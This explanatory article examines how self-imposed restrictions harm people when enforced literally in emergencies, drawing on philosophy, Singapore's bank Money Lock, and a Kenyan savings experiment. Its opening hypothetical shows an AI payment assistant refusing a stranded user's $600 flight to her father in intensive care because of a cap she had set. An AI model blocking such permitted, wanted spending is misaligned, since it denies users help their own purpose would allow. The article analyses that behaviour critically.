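# Harm from enforcing precommitments too literally in emergencies

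## What it means to enforce a self-imposed rule too literally

A precommitment is a restriction that people place in advance on their own later choices. Suppose a user who has been overspending tells the AI assistant that handles her payments to refuse any purchase over $200 this month, even if she asks for an exception. Twelve days later she is stranded abroad, her father is in intensive care back home, and the only flight that would get her there tonight costs $600. The assistant follows her instruction exactly and refuses to buy the ticket, although she would almost certainly have wanted it to make an exception.

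The scene is invented, but the arrangement is common. People lock savings away until a fixed date, block a former partner's number, set a phone to close an app after an hour, or sign a refusal of some medical treatment. The enforcer who later applies the restriction may be a device, a bank, a doctor, a program or, more recently, an AI agent given a spending limit. Usually people get what they asked for. The harm at issue arises when the enforcer applies the restriction word for word in an emergency that the person who set it did not have in mind.

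### Ulysses and the mast

The standard illustration of precommitment comes from book 12 of the *Odyssey*. Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, and he wants to hear it and survive. He orders his crew to tie him upright to the mast and to bind him more tightly if he begs for release, then plugs their ears with wax. When he hears the singing, he longs for more and signals with a frown for the men to free him. Two of them add stronger ropes while the others row on. Once they are out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and untie him.

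The economist Thomas Schelling gave two lectures on why people restrict their own later choices. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) contrasts this behaviour with ordinary planning. A traveller who knows that she will want to watch a film tonight normally books a hotel room with a television, but some travellers foresee the same wish and ask for a room without one for that reason. They expect to want something later that they now judge bad for them. Schelling wrote, "I now prefer to frustrate my later preferences." His examples include dessert, cigarettes, gambling and violence while drunk.

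The political theorist Jon Elster defined precommitment formally, and Verbeek (2007) restates his definition. Let *N* be the set of options a person will have later if she does nothing now, and *A* the set she will have if she acts now. She commits herself if *A* is a proper subset of *N*, meaning that acting removes at least one option and adds none. On Verbeek's reading, Elster recommended removing options because he doubted that people can choose against a preference they hold when choosing. If they cannot, resolve will not help Ulysses once he hears the Sirens, so he needs to be tied up beforehand.

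A precommitment can meet the definition and still remove the wrong options. For the user with the $200 cap, *N* contains a $600 coat and a $600 flight home. She wanted to stop herself from buying the coat, but the cap also ruled out the flight.

### Letter and spirit

She could have listed exceptions when she set the cap. Contract lawyers have studied why people leave such gaps even in important agreements, and O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* groups the reasons into three. Drafting takes time and money, and sometimes damages goodwill. People have limited foresight and tend to overlook bad outcomes, even ones that are not especially unlikely. They also cannot be sure how a court will later interpret what they wrote. O'Keefe is writing about agreements meant to survive the upheaval that advanced AI might bring, but one of his examples is a wartime lease on a neon sign. The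 government restricted lighting at night, which left the renter with a long contract for a sign he could no longer use. Someone setting a spending cap has the same limits and usually gives the wording far less thought than a commercial tenant does.

More careful drafting would help only up to a point. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that the mismatch between a rule and its purpose is inherent in rules. A rule applies to a class of cases defined by some feature that only roughly tracks the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age of sixteen exists to keep irresponsible drivers off the road, yet it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, Schauer (1991) wrote that even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may fail to serve it in a circumstance "neither imagined nor imaginable" when its author wrote it.

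The letter of a restriction is its wording, and the spirit is the purpose for which the person set it. The wording can prohibit more than the purpose requires, or less. A "No dogs allowed" sign in a restaurant excludes a well-behaved guide dog, which its purpose does not require, and fails to exclude a bear. The $200 cap likewise blocks the flight home and allows ten impulse purchases at $199 each. Schauer observed that admitting the guide dog seems to claim less authority than extending the sign to bears, though he warned that this depends on which errors by officials one fears more. Similarly, an assistant that allows the flight claims less authority than one that starts blocking $199 purchases on its own initiative.

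Courts sometimes apply a rule literally even when the result looks absurd. Schauer cites *United States v. Locke*, in which a badly drafted statute required a filing "before December 31". The claimants filed on December 31, and the US Supreme Court enforced the literal deadline.

In Book 5 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that general laws are bound to go wrong in some cases because human affairs vary, not because the law or the lawgiver is at fault. In such cases, he says, the judge should supply what the lawgiver "would have said had he been present". He calls this correction equity and compares it to the flexible lead rule that builders on Lesbos used, which bends to the shape of the stone.

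If the assistant applies Aristotle's formula to a precommitment, it should buy the ticket. But precommitments raise a problem that Aristotle did not face. His judge has to work out what an absent lawgiver would have wanted, while the person who set a spending cap is available and willing to say. She is answering under pressure, though, and she set the cap because she distrusted the answers she would give later.

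Reading a rule for its spirit every time has another drawback. Schauer argued that if officials may set a rule aside whenever doing so would better serve its purpose, the rule is only advice to them. He also argued that rules are of little use where the same decision-maker writes and applies them. A person relying on willpower is in much the same position, because she can rewrite her rule whenever she applies it. Using an enforcer helps her by separating the two roles, but she loses that benefit if the enforcer reconsiders the rule at every request.

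Schauer described a middle course, which he thought American judges mostly follow, of treating a rule as a strong presumption. Judges apply the rule even when the result is somewhat worse than they would like, and set it aside only for a very strong reason. Critics reply that nobody can know whether such a reason exists without examining the whole case, which would make the presumption empty. Schauer tentatively answered that a judge can take a quick look and follow the rule unless such a reason is obvious. An emergency such as a parent in intensive care would be obvious to most people, but an enforcer can respond only to what it can detect, and a timed lock detects only the time.

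### Wrongful blocks and wrongful releases

An enforcer asked to lift a self-imposed restriction can make two mistakes. It can enforce the restriction when the person who set it would have wanted an exception (a wrongful block), or it can lift the restriction in a case that the person set it to stop (a wrongful release).

| | The person who set it would have wanted an exception | The person set it to stop exactly this |
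|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer refuses** | Wrongful block: no flight to the hospital | Correct refusal: no $600 coat |
| **Enforcer lifts the restriction** | Correct release: she flies home | Wrongful release: she buys the coat |

The enforcer chooses the row by refusing or agreeing, but it has to guess the column from what it hears. A more lenient policy therefore moves requests from both columns into the lower row. Suppose, for illustration, that 4 of 100 requests to lift a cap belong in the left-hand column, where refusing is a mistake. An enforcer that always refuses commits four wrongful blocks and no wrongful releases. One that always agrees commits no wrongful blocks and 96 wrongful releases. One that agrees whenever the person mentions a hospital might rescue three of the four but also release money to ten people who have learned to mention a hospital. Compared with always refusing, that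 is three fewer wrongful blocks and ten more wrongful releases. An enforcer with better information, such as one that can telephone the ward, may reduce both kinds of mistake.

The best mix depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *q* be the chance that the request belongs in the left-hand column, *B* the harm from a wrongful block and *R* the harm from a wrongful release. The expected harm is *qB* from refusing and (1 − *q*)*R* from lifting the restriction, so lifting it is better when *q* is greater than *R*/(*B* + *R*). If missing a father's last hours is fifty times as bad as one needless purchase, the assistant should buy the ticket once it thinks the story has more than a 1 in 51 chance of being true (about 2%). If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should wait until the story is more likely true than not.

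That calculation understates the harm of leniency. Once users know the bar is low, they learn which claims will get the restriction lifted. False claims become more common, and *q* falls for everyone who makes the same claims honestly. *R* also has to include the damage to the restriction itself, since a cap that has been lifted twice may no longer restrain anybody.

Schauer's defence of strict rules rests on a similar comparison. He asked whether it can be wrong to prefer a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand cases to one that makes ten, even if the six come from following a rule that plainly gave the wrong result. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a single bad outcome condemns a rule. But counting mistakes is enough only if they are about equally serious, and Schauer himself multiplied frequency by harm, since six people kept from a deathbed are worse than ten unneeded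 coats. Strictness is easiest to defend where wrongful blocks lead only to lost money or annoyance, which is one reason to treat those cases separately from cases where somebody is hurt.

### What counts as a genuine emergency

Many wrongful blocks are trivial. A situation is an emergency only if serious harm is near, the ordinary way of lifting the restriction is too slow, and the person who set the restriction would have wanted an exception.

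Each of these conditions has a close parallel in law. According to a judgment published by the Nova Scotia Courts, Canada's defence of necessity excuses some crimes committed under extreme pressure, but only if the accused faced direct and imminent peril and had no reasonable legal alternative. The defence does not depend on what the person who made the rule wanted, because the accused did not write the criminal law. Medicine offers a closer parallel on that point. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient without consent, and LSU Law Center's *The Emergency Exception* explains this permission by what a reasonable person would want. A precommitment needs a more personal standard, based on the wishes of the particular person who set the restriction, however unusual.

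In the first example, a man has locked his savings until December, and in August a hospital asks for $1,500 before it will operate on his daughter. Delay could injure her, the lock has four months to run, and it is hard to imagine that he meant it to cover this. All three conditions hold, provided he cannot raise the money in time another way. If he could put the deposit on a credit card, this would not be an emergency in the sense used here.

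A missed sale meets fewer of these conditions. Suppose a laptop that the user needs for work drops from $900 to $600 until midnight, but her spending cap stays in place until the end of the month. The ordinary way of lifting it is certainly too slow. If she would have allowed the purchase had she thought of it, as she might have, the refusal is a wrongful block. But the loss is $300, and she can bear it. US tax rules draw a comparable line for some locked pension savings. An IRS letter lists imminent eviction, medical bills and a family funeral among the things that may count as an unforeseeable emergency. It excludes buying a home and paying college tuition, which are large and respectable expenses but ones people can usually foresee.

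Of the three, a craving described as an emergency is the hardest to handle in practice. A man who has banned himself from gambling sites says that he must get in tonight or he will fall apart. His distress may be real, and the ban will certainly outlast the evening. But he fails the last condition, because he imposed the ban for exactly this kind of evening. He may sound just like the father at the hospital, or even more insistent.

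People also tend to extend exceptions beyond the cases that justify them. According to the LSU Law Center, the main abuse of emergency treatment is using it for chronically ill patients who cannot consent and need only routine care. A guardian should decide for these patients, but calling their care an emergency is quicker.

### The later self who asks for release

Schelling anticipated most of these problems. He listed "unforeseen emergencies" among the dangers of letting people bind themselves by law. His examples, which were hypothetical rather than recorded cases, were people who had sworn never to see their children again and now need to, and people who gave up their driving licences and now need to drive. He thought such emergencies called for a way out that nobody could abuse to undo the original commitment. For someone who has had himself locked up to quit a habit, he proposed that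 an inspector find out why he is screaming. If he only wants cigarettes or heroin, the authorities can certify that and ignore the screaming.

The inspector is needed because neither the person's earlier self nor their later self is a reliable judge of whether the restriction should apply. The earlier self set it calmly and with the long term in mind, but didn't know the present facts. The later self knows those facts, but is also the one the restriction is meant to restrain. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know "which Ulysses to trust."

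In Homer, the crew's task is unusually easy. They know what the temptation is, roughly where it begins and ends, and that Ulysses will plead, and they cannot hear him. Elster, in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), an earlier book with the same title, drew attention to the wax in the crew's ears because it shows that Ulysses bound other people as well as himself. The wax also blocks any warning, so if Ulysses had spotted a rock ahead from the mast, the crew could not have told his frown from a plea for release. A month-long spending cap lasts far longer than the passage past the Sirens and covers far more than one known temptation, so there are many more chances for an emergency to arise.

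The terms "wrongful block" and "wrongful release" favor the earlier self because both mistakes are defined by what the person who set the restriction wanted. Schelling was not sure that the earlier self should always prevail. He opened his lectures with a film scene in which sailors hold down Captain Ahab, who has just lost a leg, while the ship's blacksmith cauterizes the stump. Ahab begs them to stop. Schelling at first thought they were obviously right to go on, but he came to doubt his confidence, noting that it is easy to approve of the hot iron when one is not about to be burned. He also worried that the wrong self might act first and bind the better one. In his view, when both selves have a real claim, the enforcer is dividing benefits and burdens between them, and cannot decide how to do so by asking which self is authentic.

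Even an enforcer that sides with the earlier self has to find out what has happened since, often by listening to the later self. A request for release may reflect new information, a change in what the person wants, or both. Schelling imagined making a friend promise to ignore all his later pleas, and then pleading that the self who demanded the promise "couldn't know what I know now". The woman at the airport can truthfully say that, and so can a smoker on his third day without cigarettes, who has learned how bad the craving gets.

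## Bank money locks in Singapore and the customer who needs cash at once

Since November 2023, bank customers in Singapore have been able to lock part of their savings so that nobody, including them, can move the money online. Most banks call the feature Money Lock. It protects customers from thieves who take over their phones or trick them into giving up their passwords. DBS (2023) described the design of its version as "digitally in, only physically out". A customer can lock money from the bank's app within minutes, but has to go to a machine to unlock it.

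MoneySense's *Money Lock feature*, a government guide for consumers, gives the example of a customer with S$5,000 who needs only S$1,000 for regular expenses and locks the other S$4,000. A thief who gets into the account can then take at most S$1,000. But OCBC customers also cannot use locked money to pay bills, taxes, loan instalments or insurance premiums, withdraw it as cash, or move it to another account of their own. Locked money still earns interest.

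The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* reports that about 589,000 customers had locked close to S$49 billion by 30 June 2026, an average of about S$83,000 each. A year earlier, Fintech News Singapore reported that more than 370,000 customers had locked just over S$30 billion.

A Money Lock customer mainly wants protection from a stranger who can impersonate him, but the lock also gives him the protection Ulysses wanted, which was from his own wishes. The Singapore Police Force found that victims transferred the money themselves in 80.8% of the scams reported in the first half of 2026. Because the lock also restrains the customer after somebody has frightened or charmed him, it is a precommitment in the full sense.

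### How each bank releases the money

Every bank checks the customer's identity before it unlocks anything, but the checks differ. UOB instantly releases any amount the customer chooses at any of its cash machines in Singapore. It does not accept requests by phone, app or any other regular channel. POSB's *Lock your money like you lock your valuables* describes a similar arrangement at DBS and its sister brand POSB, with more than 1,200 machines. Customers can unlock ordinary accounts there at any hour, and the bank's separate digiVault accounts between 8am and 8pm. OCBC also releases money at once at its machines and branches in Singapore. Its machines require a card and PIN, and a customer who has lost the card may wait five working days for the bank to post a new one.

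Two banks require customers to visit a branch to unlock their money. Standard Chartered then releases the full sum the same day. CIMB customers can apply by phone to lock their money but must complete a form at a branch to unlock it.

The remaining routes are remote, and all are slower. According to HL Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, customers can call between 9am and 6pm from Monday to Friday, and the bank releases the money by the next working day. Citibank's *Money Lock* offers instant release at the bank's machines in Singapore, or a hotline that takes requests from 8am to 8pm. Staff review each request and contact the customer within two days. If they can't reach the customer after three calls, they cancel the request.

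OCBC also lets customers unlock money remotely, but only if they live overseas, so a Singapore resident on holiday does not qualify. Overseas customers send a message through the app or website and wait up to four working days for a call. OCBC advises them not to use the lock unless they can wait that long.

Trust Bank, a digital bank, instead has the customer tap a physical bank card against his phone, enter a six-digit code and wait 12 hours before he can withdraw, according to the bank's *Trust Lock*. If his phone cannot read the card, he has to verify his identity in person at the bank's centre in Singapore.

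### A hospital deposit on a Friday night

Suppose a woman from Singapore is on holiday in Bangkok when her son develops appendicitis. At 10pm on Friday, Singapore time, the hospital asks for S$6,000 before it will operate. She has S$12,000 in her account but has locked S$10,000 of it, so she can pay only S$2,000. She has her bank card with her. How soon she can unlock the rest depends almost entirely on her bank.

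| Bank | What she can do from Bangkok | When she can expect the money |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Bank | Tap her card and enter her code at once | About 10am on Saturday |
| Citibank | Call the hotline at 8am on Saturday | After a call due by Monday morning |
| HL Bank | Call at 9am on Monday | By Tuesday |
| OCBC, POSB, UOB | Nothing | When she reaches a machine in Singapore |
| Standard Chartered, CIMB | Nothing | When she reaches an open branch in Singapore |

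The Citibank timing assumes that the hotline takes calls at weekends and that the two days include Sunday. If she lived in Bangkok and banked with OCBC, she could send her message on Friday night, but the fourth working day would be Thursday.

If her account were with UOB, her quickest way to unlock the money herself might be to fly home. If she caught an early flight and reached a cash machine by noon on Saturday, she would have the money 14 hours after the hospital asked for it, two hours later than a Trust Bank customer, but she would have to leave her son alone in a foreign hospital. From London, the trip would take most of a day.

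UOB (2024) advises customers stuck overseas to top up the account. This works if the locked amount is smaller than the balance, as hers is. But UOB also suggests that customers who expect a bonus lock more than they currently have, so that the new money is protected as soon as it arrives. Had she set her lock at S$20,000, a S$6,000 transfer from her sister would have raised the balance to S$18,000 and left her unable to spend any of it. Her sister would do better to pay the hospital directly. A joint account might help more, because UOB lets either holder unlock the money if the account does not require both signatures. Her husband could then unlock it in Singapore.

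A credit card would probably solve the problem too, since a purchase on credit does not draw on the locked balance. So would a travel insurer willing to guarantee the bill. Customers who travel with no credit, no insurance and almost all their money locked are most at risk. OCBC and UOB both warn customers to think about their locked money before going overseas, which is sensible advice but depends on customers remembering the lock before they leave.

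### A patient who cannot get to the bank

People can also be unable to reach a cash machine a few streets away. A man whose stroke leaves his mind clear but confines him to bed can still unlock his money remotely if he banks with Citibank, HL Bank or Trust Bank. If his bank unlocks money only at a machine, he could give his wife his card and PIN, and the machine would accept them. But banks have good reason not to recommend this, because the Singapore Police Force describes scams in which victims hand their bank cards to a courier and tell the scammer the PIN.

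If the stroke has left him unable to make decisions, his wife needs legal authority to use an account in his name alone. Family Justice Courts' *FJC and DBS/POSB collaborate to provide families access to emergency funding* (2020) describes a fast route that the courts created with the two banks. It allows a single withdrawal of up to S$5,000 from his accounts with them. A doctor must first examine him and send a medical report to the court online. His immediate family must also agree to the application, according to the Singapore Courts.

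In a fairly quick case, the doctor sends the report on Friday morning and the wife applies at a POSB branch at 3pm. Only four branches were handling these applications in November 2022, according to the Ministry of Law's *Oral Answer by SPS Rahayu Mahzam to PQ* (2022). She does not have to attend court. The court typically replies within three working days, which here means by Wednesday afternoon, about 150 hours after the stroke. The bank then verifies the order before it pays. If the doctor's report is not ready until Monday, each of these steps happens at least a day later.

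The courts designed this route to cover a family's daily living costs after a sudden incident such as an accident, and S$5,000 may cover only a small part of a large hospital bill. They announced it almost four years before Money Lock existed, so the announcement does not address locked balances. A bank would presumably obey a court order even if the customer had locked the money.

The wife would have needed that order even if her husband had never used Money Lock. The Ministry of Law defends the requirement by saying that people who have lost mental capacity need protection from unauthorised withdrawals. The Star's *POSB staff in Singapore foil daughter’s demands to access dad’s funds* (2025) illustrates the concern with the case of a woman who told a POSB branch that her father was becoming forgetful and asked to become joint holder of his account, which held less than S$5,000. The staff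 said they needed to speak to him, and they repeatedly turned her away after noticing how uneasy he was.

The lock adds to the family's trouble by making automatic payments fail. Without it, the man's account would keep paying his insurance premiums and household bills while he was unconscious. Because most of the balance is locked, those payments start to fail as soon as the rest runs out, and he could lose insurance cover when he most needs it. UOB exempts regular repayments of its own mortgages, car loans and credit cards to spare customers accidental late fees, but it does not exempt insurance premiums.

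He could have prepared for this by making a lasting power of attorney, which names someone to manage his affairs if he loses mental capacity. About 404,000 Singaporeans had registered one by 20 February 2026, according to The Online Citizen's *Singapore to permanently waive Lasting Power of Attorney application fees for citizens* (2026). Far more people have locked money, and some of the 404,000 have presumably never used Money Lock.

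### Reported harm

Both of these cases are hypothetical. There are no known reports of a Money Lock customer missing treatment or suffering other serious harm because a bank would not release money in time. There is also no public count of smaller losses, such as the late fees OCBC warns customers they may incur when a scheduled payment fails.

The nearest official discussion concerns accounts frozen by the police, a restriction that the account holders had not chosen and could not lift at a cash machine. In April 2026 a member of parliament asked whether people under investigation for scams could get money for daily living while their accounts were frozen, as recorded in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Access to funds and recourse for individuals with frozen bank accounts* (2026).

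The lack of reports from 589,000 customers is mildly reassuring. Most of them live near a machine that will unlock their money in minutes, and many of the rest can borrow. The lack of reports is weaker evidence about travellers and patients, who make up a small share of users at any moment and may be too preoccupied to complain to a bank. OCBC at least foresaw the problem, since its help page includes a question about needing locked money urgently. For customers living overseas, the answer is that the bank cannot release it immediately.

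### Why a claim of urgency is a warning sign

An emergency hotline that released money to anyone with a convincing story would have helped the mother in Bangkok, but it would also help scammers, who routinely invent emergencies. In the first half of 2026, the Singapore Police Force recorded 391 cases in which scammers took over a WhatsApp account and messaged the owner's contacts, sometimes asking for an emergency loan. In another 1,363 cases, scammers posed as government officials, often accusing victims of money laundering and telling them to move their savings to a "safety account". Victims of that scam lost an average of about S$66,600.

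The Straits Times' *‘They said I had to appear in court’* describes how scammers deceived a communications professional it calls June. A man claiming to be from Citibank called her at work at about 11am on a Friday in February 2025. He passed her to people posing as a police officer and an official of Singapore's central bank, who said she was a suspect and had to protect her assets. They told her to move at least 80% of her money to a new account at GXS Bank, a digital bank. She had moved about half of that from her DBS account when DBS called and stopped her. The episode took three to four hours. If DBS had asked her at noon whether this was an emergency, she would sincerely have said yes.

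A calculation with invented numbers shows how much a claim of urgency should raise a bank's suspicion of a scam. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests to release locked money come from people caught up in a scam, that all 50 call their request urgent, and that 95 of the 950 honest requests are urgent. The bank should put the chance of a scam at 5% before hearing any reason, and at 50 in 145, or about 34%, after hearing that the request is urgent.

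Under the earlier formula for weighing wrongful blocks against wrongful releases, the bank should then agree only if a wrongful release would be less than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful block. Delaying a child's operation is harmful enough to meet that standard easily. But scammers would soon coach their victims to mention an operation, which would lower the odds that such a request is genuine.

Some scam victims keep believing the scammer's story even after someone tells them it is false. Since July 2025, police in Singapore have been able to order banks to restrict the accounts of people who insist on paying a scammer. The Singapore Police Force had issued 18 such orders by the end of June 2026.

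A bank can make release harder by requiring the customer to appear in person or by making him wait, and these methods protect against different scams. A thief in another country who controls a customer's phone cannot put a card into a machine in Singapore. But a machine that unlocks money instantly does little to stop a frightened customer who walks there with the scammer still on the line. June could have done that during her lunch break. Trust Bank's 12-hour wait would have lasted at least eight hours longer than her scam. When the bank introduced the wait, Techgoondu, a Singapore technology site, said it could stop victims from hurriedly sending money under duress.

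The two methods also block legitimate customers in different ways. Requiring a visit to a machine delays a healthy customer in Singapore by a few minutes but shuts out a traveller completely. A 12-hour wait delays both equally, so it is better for the mother in Bangkok and worse for a father who needs money for a deposit at a hospital across the road from his bank.

Since October 2025, major banks have also held or blocked some transfers that drain large sums from an account, whether or not the customer has locked any money. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 Oct 2025* (2025) acknowledges that customers may face delays with larger transactions. DBS telephoned June, which was more useful. A call lets the bank ask about the case, including who told the customer to move the money, and it could help an honest customer as much as it helped her.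 But it requires trained staff and a customer who will tell them the truth.

### Blocking only one kind of spending

Several British banks offer a much narrower restriction that blocks only gambling. Businesses that accept cards have a code for their line of trade, and the bank declines card payments to those with a gambling code. A customer who has switched on the block can still pay a hospital deposit or buy a flight home at three in the morning without needing an override.

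This also makes it safer to be strict about lifting the block. Some banks make customers wait before they can switch it off, and a long wait does little harm because it is hard to think of an emergency that requires placing a bet. But a determined gambler can get around a narrow block by withdrawing cash, transferring money to a friend or finding a site with the wrong merchant code.

Money Lock could not work in the same way, because scammers' accounts carry no code that identifies them. June sent her money to an account at an ordinary Singapore bank, and the payment looked like any other transfer. A bank could instead keep money locked except for payments to recipients that a scammer is unlikely to control. UOB already lets locked money go towards its own loans and public transport fares. Adding Singapore's public hospitals to that list would probably give thieves very little to exploit.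 The hospital in Bangkok would be harder to add, because the bank would first have to verify that the account belonged to a hospital.

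## Savings boxes in Kenya that could not be opened for illness

Locking up savings can do harm even if nobody is ever refused a withdrawal. People who fear that they will need their money in an emergency may lock away little of it, which leaves them with little protection from overspending. The economists Pascaline Dupas and Jonathan Robinson reported signs of this effect in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?* (2013), based on an experiment in western Kenya. They offered people several ways of saving for health costs, some much easier to draw on than others, and tracked what they bought and whether they could pay for treatment when somebody fell ill.

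### Four ways to save

The participants belonged to rotating savings groups, in which everyone pays into a pot at each meeting and one member takes it home. In 2008 the researchers found 143 suitable groups and randomly assigned them to a comparison group or one of four savings schemes. Thirty groups had closed or declined to take part before learning their assignment, which left 113. The researchers surveyed 771 members of the remaining groups. About three-quarters of those surveyed were women, and members earned around 600 Kenyan shillings ($8) a week on average. Everyone, including the comparison group, heard a talk about products that prevent illness, such as bednets and water chlorine, and set a savings goal for health.

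Members offered a "Safe Box" received a metal box with a slot, a padlock and the key. They could open it whenever they liked and spend the money on anything.

The "Lockbox" was identical, except that a programme officer kept the key. Savers were supposed to phone the officer when they reached their goal, and the officer would open the box at the shop so they could buy the preventive product they had chosen. In practice, the officer could not stop a saver who demanded the cash for something else, but only 6% of savers thought they could have the box opened for another purpose.

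In the "Health Pot" scheme, members paid into a second group pot to buy a particular product. If ten members wanted a bednet costing 250 shillings, each would pay 25 shillings per meeting and one would receive a net each time. This put pressure on members to keep paying, and all but the last got a net sooner than by saving alone.

The "Health Savings Account" was an individual account for medical emergencies. The group's treasurer held the money, with instructions to pay it out only for health costs such as clinic fees and medicines.

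### What each scheme changed

Over the following year, people in the comparison group spent an average of 258 shillings on preventive products. At the end of the year, 31% said that in the past three months somebody in their household had needed treatment or medicine they could not afford. The table shows how each scheme changed these figures, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

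| Scheme | Using it after a year | Preventive spending (shillings) | Share unable to afford treatment (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Box | 71% of 101 people | +169 (86) | −8 (6) |
| Lockbox | 66% of 180 | +58 (63) | −3 (6) |
| Health Pot | 72% of 113 | +331 (99) | −1 (6) |
| Health Savings Account | 97% of 209 | +18 (62) | −12 (6) |

The Safe Box raised preventive spending by 66% and the Health Pot by 128%. The Lockbox had no detectable effect, even though two-thirds of the people offered one had money in it.

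Other accounts of the experiment give different percentage increases for the Safe Box. The published article gives 66% after adjusting for individual traits such as age and sex, and 75% without that adjustment. A later brief by Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, uses the 75%, along with an unadjusted 25% for the Lockbox that could easily be due to chance. The working paper, Dupas and Robinson (2012), gives 66%, and an earlier draft, Dupas and Robinson (2011), gives "at least 68 percent". These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate, which is compatible with anything from almost no increase to an increase of about 130%.

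The direct comparison between the two boxes is less certain than the headline results suggest. Safe Box owners spent 112 shillings more than Lockbox owners on prevention, but the standard error was 82, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence on savings goals is stronger. Safe Box owners were 17 percentage points more likely than Lockbox owners to reach the goal they had set, with a standard error of 6. But people chose their goals after learning which box they would get, which weakens this comparison.

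The measured harm is therefore that Lockbox owners achieved less than they probably would have with a key. Dupas and Robinson describe no case of an officer turning away a saver whose child was ill. Lockbox owners were also no less able to afford treatment than people with no box.

### Why savers may hold back

Dupas and Robinson begin their explanation with the risk of illness. Suppose a mother is saving for a 250-shilling bednet and puts 25 shillings a week into a Lockbox. In the eighth week, when she has saved 200 shillings, her toddler develops a fever and treatment at the clinic costs 200 shillings. She believes the money in the box can be spent only on a bednet, so she has to borrow or go without treatment. If she foresees this at the start, she may put in only 10 shillings a week and keep the rest at hand. Saving for the net then takes 25 weeks instead of ten, and she may well spend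 the money she kept on something else.

A saver would have good reason to foresee that her child might fall ill before she reached her goal. Participants reported that 34% of their children under five had had malaria in the previous month, though this is probably too high because families tend to call any fever malaria. Participants expected to take two and a half months to reach their savings goals. If a child had an independent 34% risk of malaria each month, the chance of at least one episode in that time would be about two in three.

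Let *p* be the chance that a saver will need a shilling for an emergency before the box opens, *L* the harm if she cannot reach it, and *T* the value of the lock's extra protection from temptation, compared with a box with a key. Locking the shilling away makes sense only if *T* is greater than *pL*. On this account, *T* was not greater than *pL* for most people in the experiment.

*T* should be large for people whose relatives and friends often ask them for money. About a sixth of the sample had recently given money to others without asking for any themselves. Among them, the Lockbox did raise preventive spending, by about 283 shillings. This fits the explanation, since they would probably have given away any money they could reach. But only a few dozen of them had a Lockbox, and the estimate is only marginally significant. Dupas and Robinson say they chose this comparison in advance, but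 their entry in the AEA trial registry dates from 2016, three years after publication.

### Other explanations

Having a safe place to keep money may explain why the Safe Box worked, but not why the Lockbox did worse, since both were equally secure. Theft seems to have mattered little, as only 6% of owners mentioned it when researchers asked why the box had helped. More said that it gave them somewhere to put small change or kept the money out of easy reach, and 81% found it easier to refuse requests from outside the household when their money was in the box. Setting money aside for a purpose seems to have restrained their spending while still letting them open the box to treat a fever.

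Later work supports the value of such boxes. In *Saving for Multiple Financial Needs* (2019), Aggarwal, Brailovskaya and Robinson gave small-business owners in Malawi boxes with keys. Owners offered several boxes saved about 30% more than those offered one.

Delay is a more serious rival explanation. Some Lockbox owners may have been taking longer to reach their goals, and preventive spending leaves out money still in a box. After a year, the average balance among everyone offered a box was about 378 shillings in the Lockbox group and 221 in the Safe Box group, a larger gap than the 112-shilling difference in spending. Dupas and Robinson accept that the Lockbox might have raised spending eventually.

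At six months, people using a Safe Box held an average of 634 shillings, compared with 321 for people using a Lockbox. The median was 200 in both groups, so the higher average came from a minority of heavy savers. The balances don't show which group had deposited more, because Safe Box owners had been free to take money out. The researchers had hoped to add up all deposits from passbooks, but most owners did not keep theirs up to date. The evidence that Lockbox owners missed their goals is therefore stronger than the evidence that they deposited less.

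Most Lockbox owners did not seem desperate to get rid of the lock. When the researchers offered them the key after six months, 75% asked the officer to keep it. Dupas and Robinson suspect inertia, because only 4% of Safe Box owners, who held their own keys, had given them to somebody else. But some people evidently valued the lock, since about 12% of Lockbox owners asked for it to continue when the programme ended.

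About 16% of participants showed what economists call present bias, meaning they were more impatient about a choice between today and next month than about the same choice a month later. They gained from neither box, although they might seem to need a lock most. Dupas and Robinson suggest that these people needed pressure to make deposits, which a lock on withdrawals does not provide.

### Money set aside for emergencies

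The Health Savings Account was also restrictive, since members were not supposed to spend the money on clothes or lend it to a cousin. But its purpose was to cover treatment when someone fell ill, which the Lockbox did not allow. Savers still get some protection from temptation, and *p* falls sharply because they can use the money for the most likely emergency.

Members used it much as intended. Nearly half of account holders withdrew money within the year, an average of 197 shillings. According to the treasurers' records, 75% of withdrawals were for health emergencies, 21% for preventive products and 4% for funerals. A treasurer who sees the members two or three times a month may know whether a member's child is really ill, which gives her an advantage over a bank that relies on self-certification.

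Members had deposited about 200 shillings each on average. Such small sums could plausibly produce the 12-point fall in the share of people unable to afford treatment, because roughly a third of the people in the comparison group who could not afford it had needed no more than that. This is close to the 39% by which the account reduced the problem.

It is less clear whether the restriction itself helped. The Safe Box reduced the share by 8 points. The 4-point difference between it and the account has a standard error of 6, so a box with a key might work just as well in an emergency. The account also had little or no effect on preventive spending.

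The researchers went back after 33 months and interviewed 310 participants. In the Health Savings Account group, 53% were still using the account, mostly for health emergencies. Four of the 18 comparison groups had started similar accounts of their own.

A later Kenyan trial, described in Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Impact of Mobile Money Savings on Transactional Sex in Western Kenya*, studied 627 women and gave some of them a mobile account labelled for emergencies and personal goals. Within three months these women had saved an extra $2 to $4 and were less likely to turn to transactional sex when a dependant fell ill. After eight months the researchers could no longer detect a difference in balances. The account relied on a label and reminders, so the trial supports saving for emergencies but provides little evidence about locking the money away.

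Private savings might also weaken the networks of friends and relatives who help one another in a crisis. In Dupas and Robinson's experiment, savings groups whose members received either kind of box were 23 to 30 percentage points more likely to have closed after 33 months. *The Effect of Promoting Savings on Informal Risk Sharing* (Dizon, Gong and Jones, 2020) found that promoting mobile savings among vulnerable Kenyan women reduced this kind of help, but the women still coped better with setbacks.

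### Savers with more cash or credit

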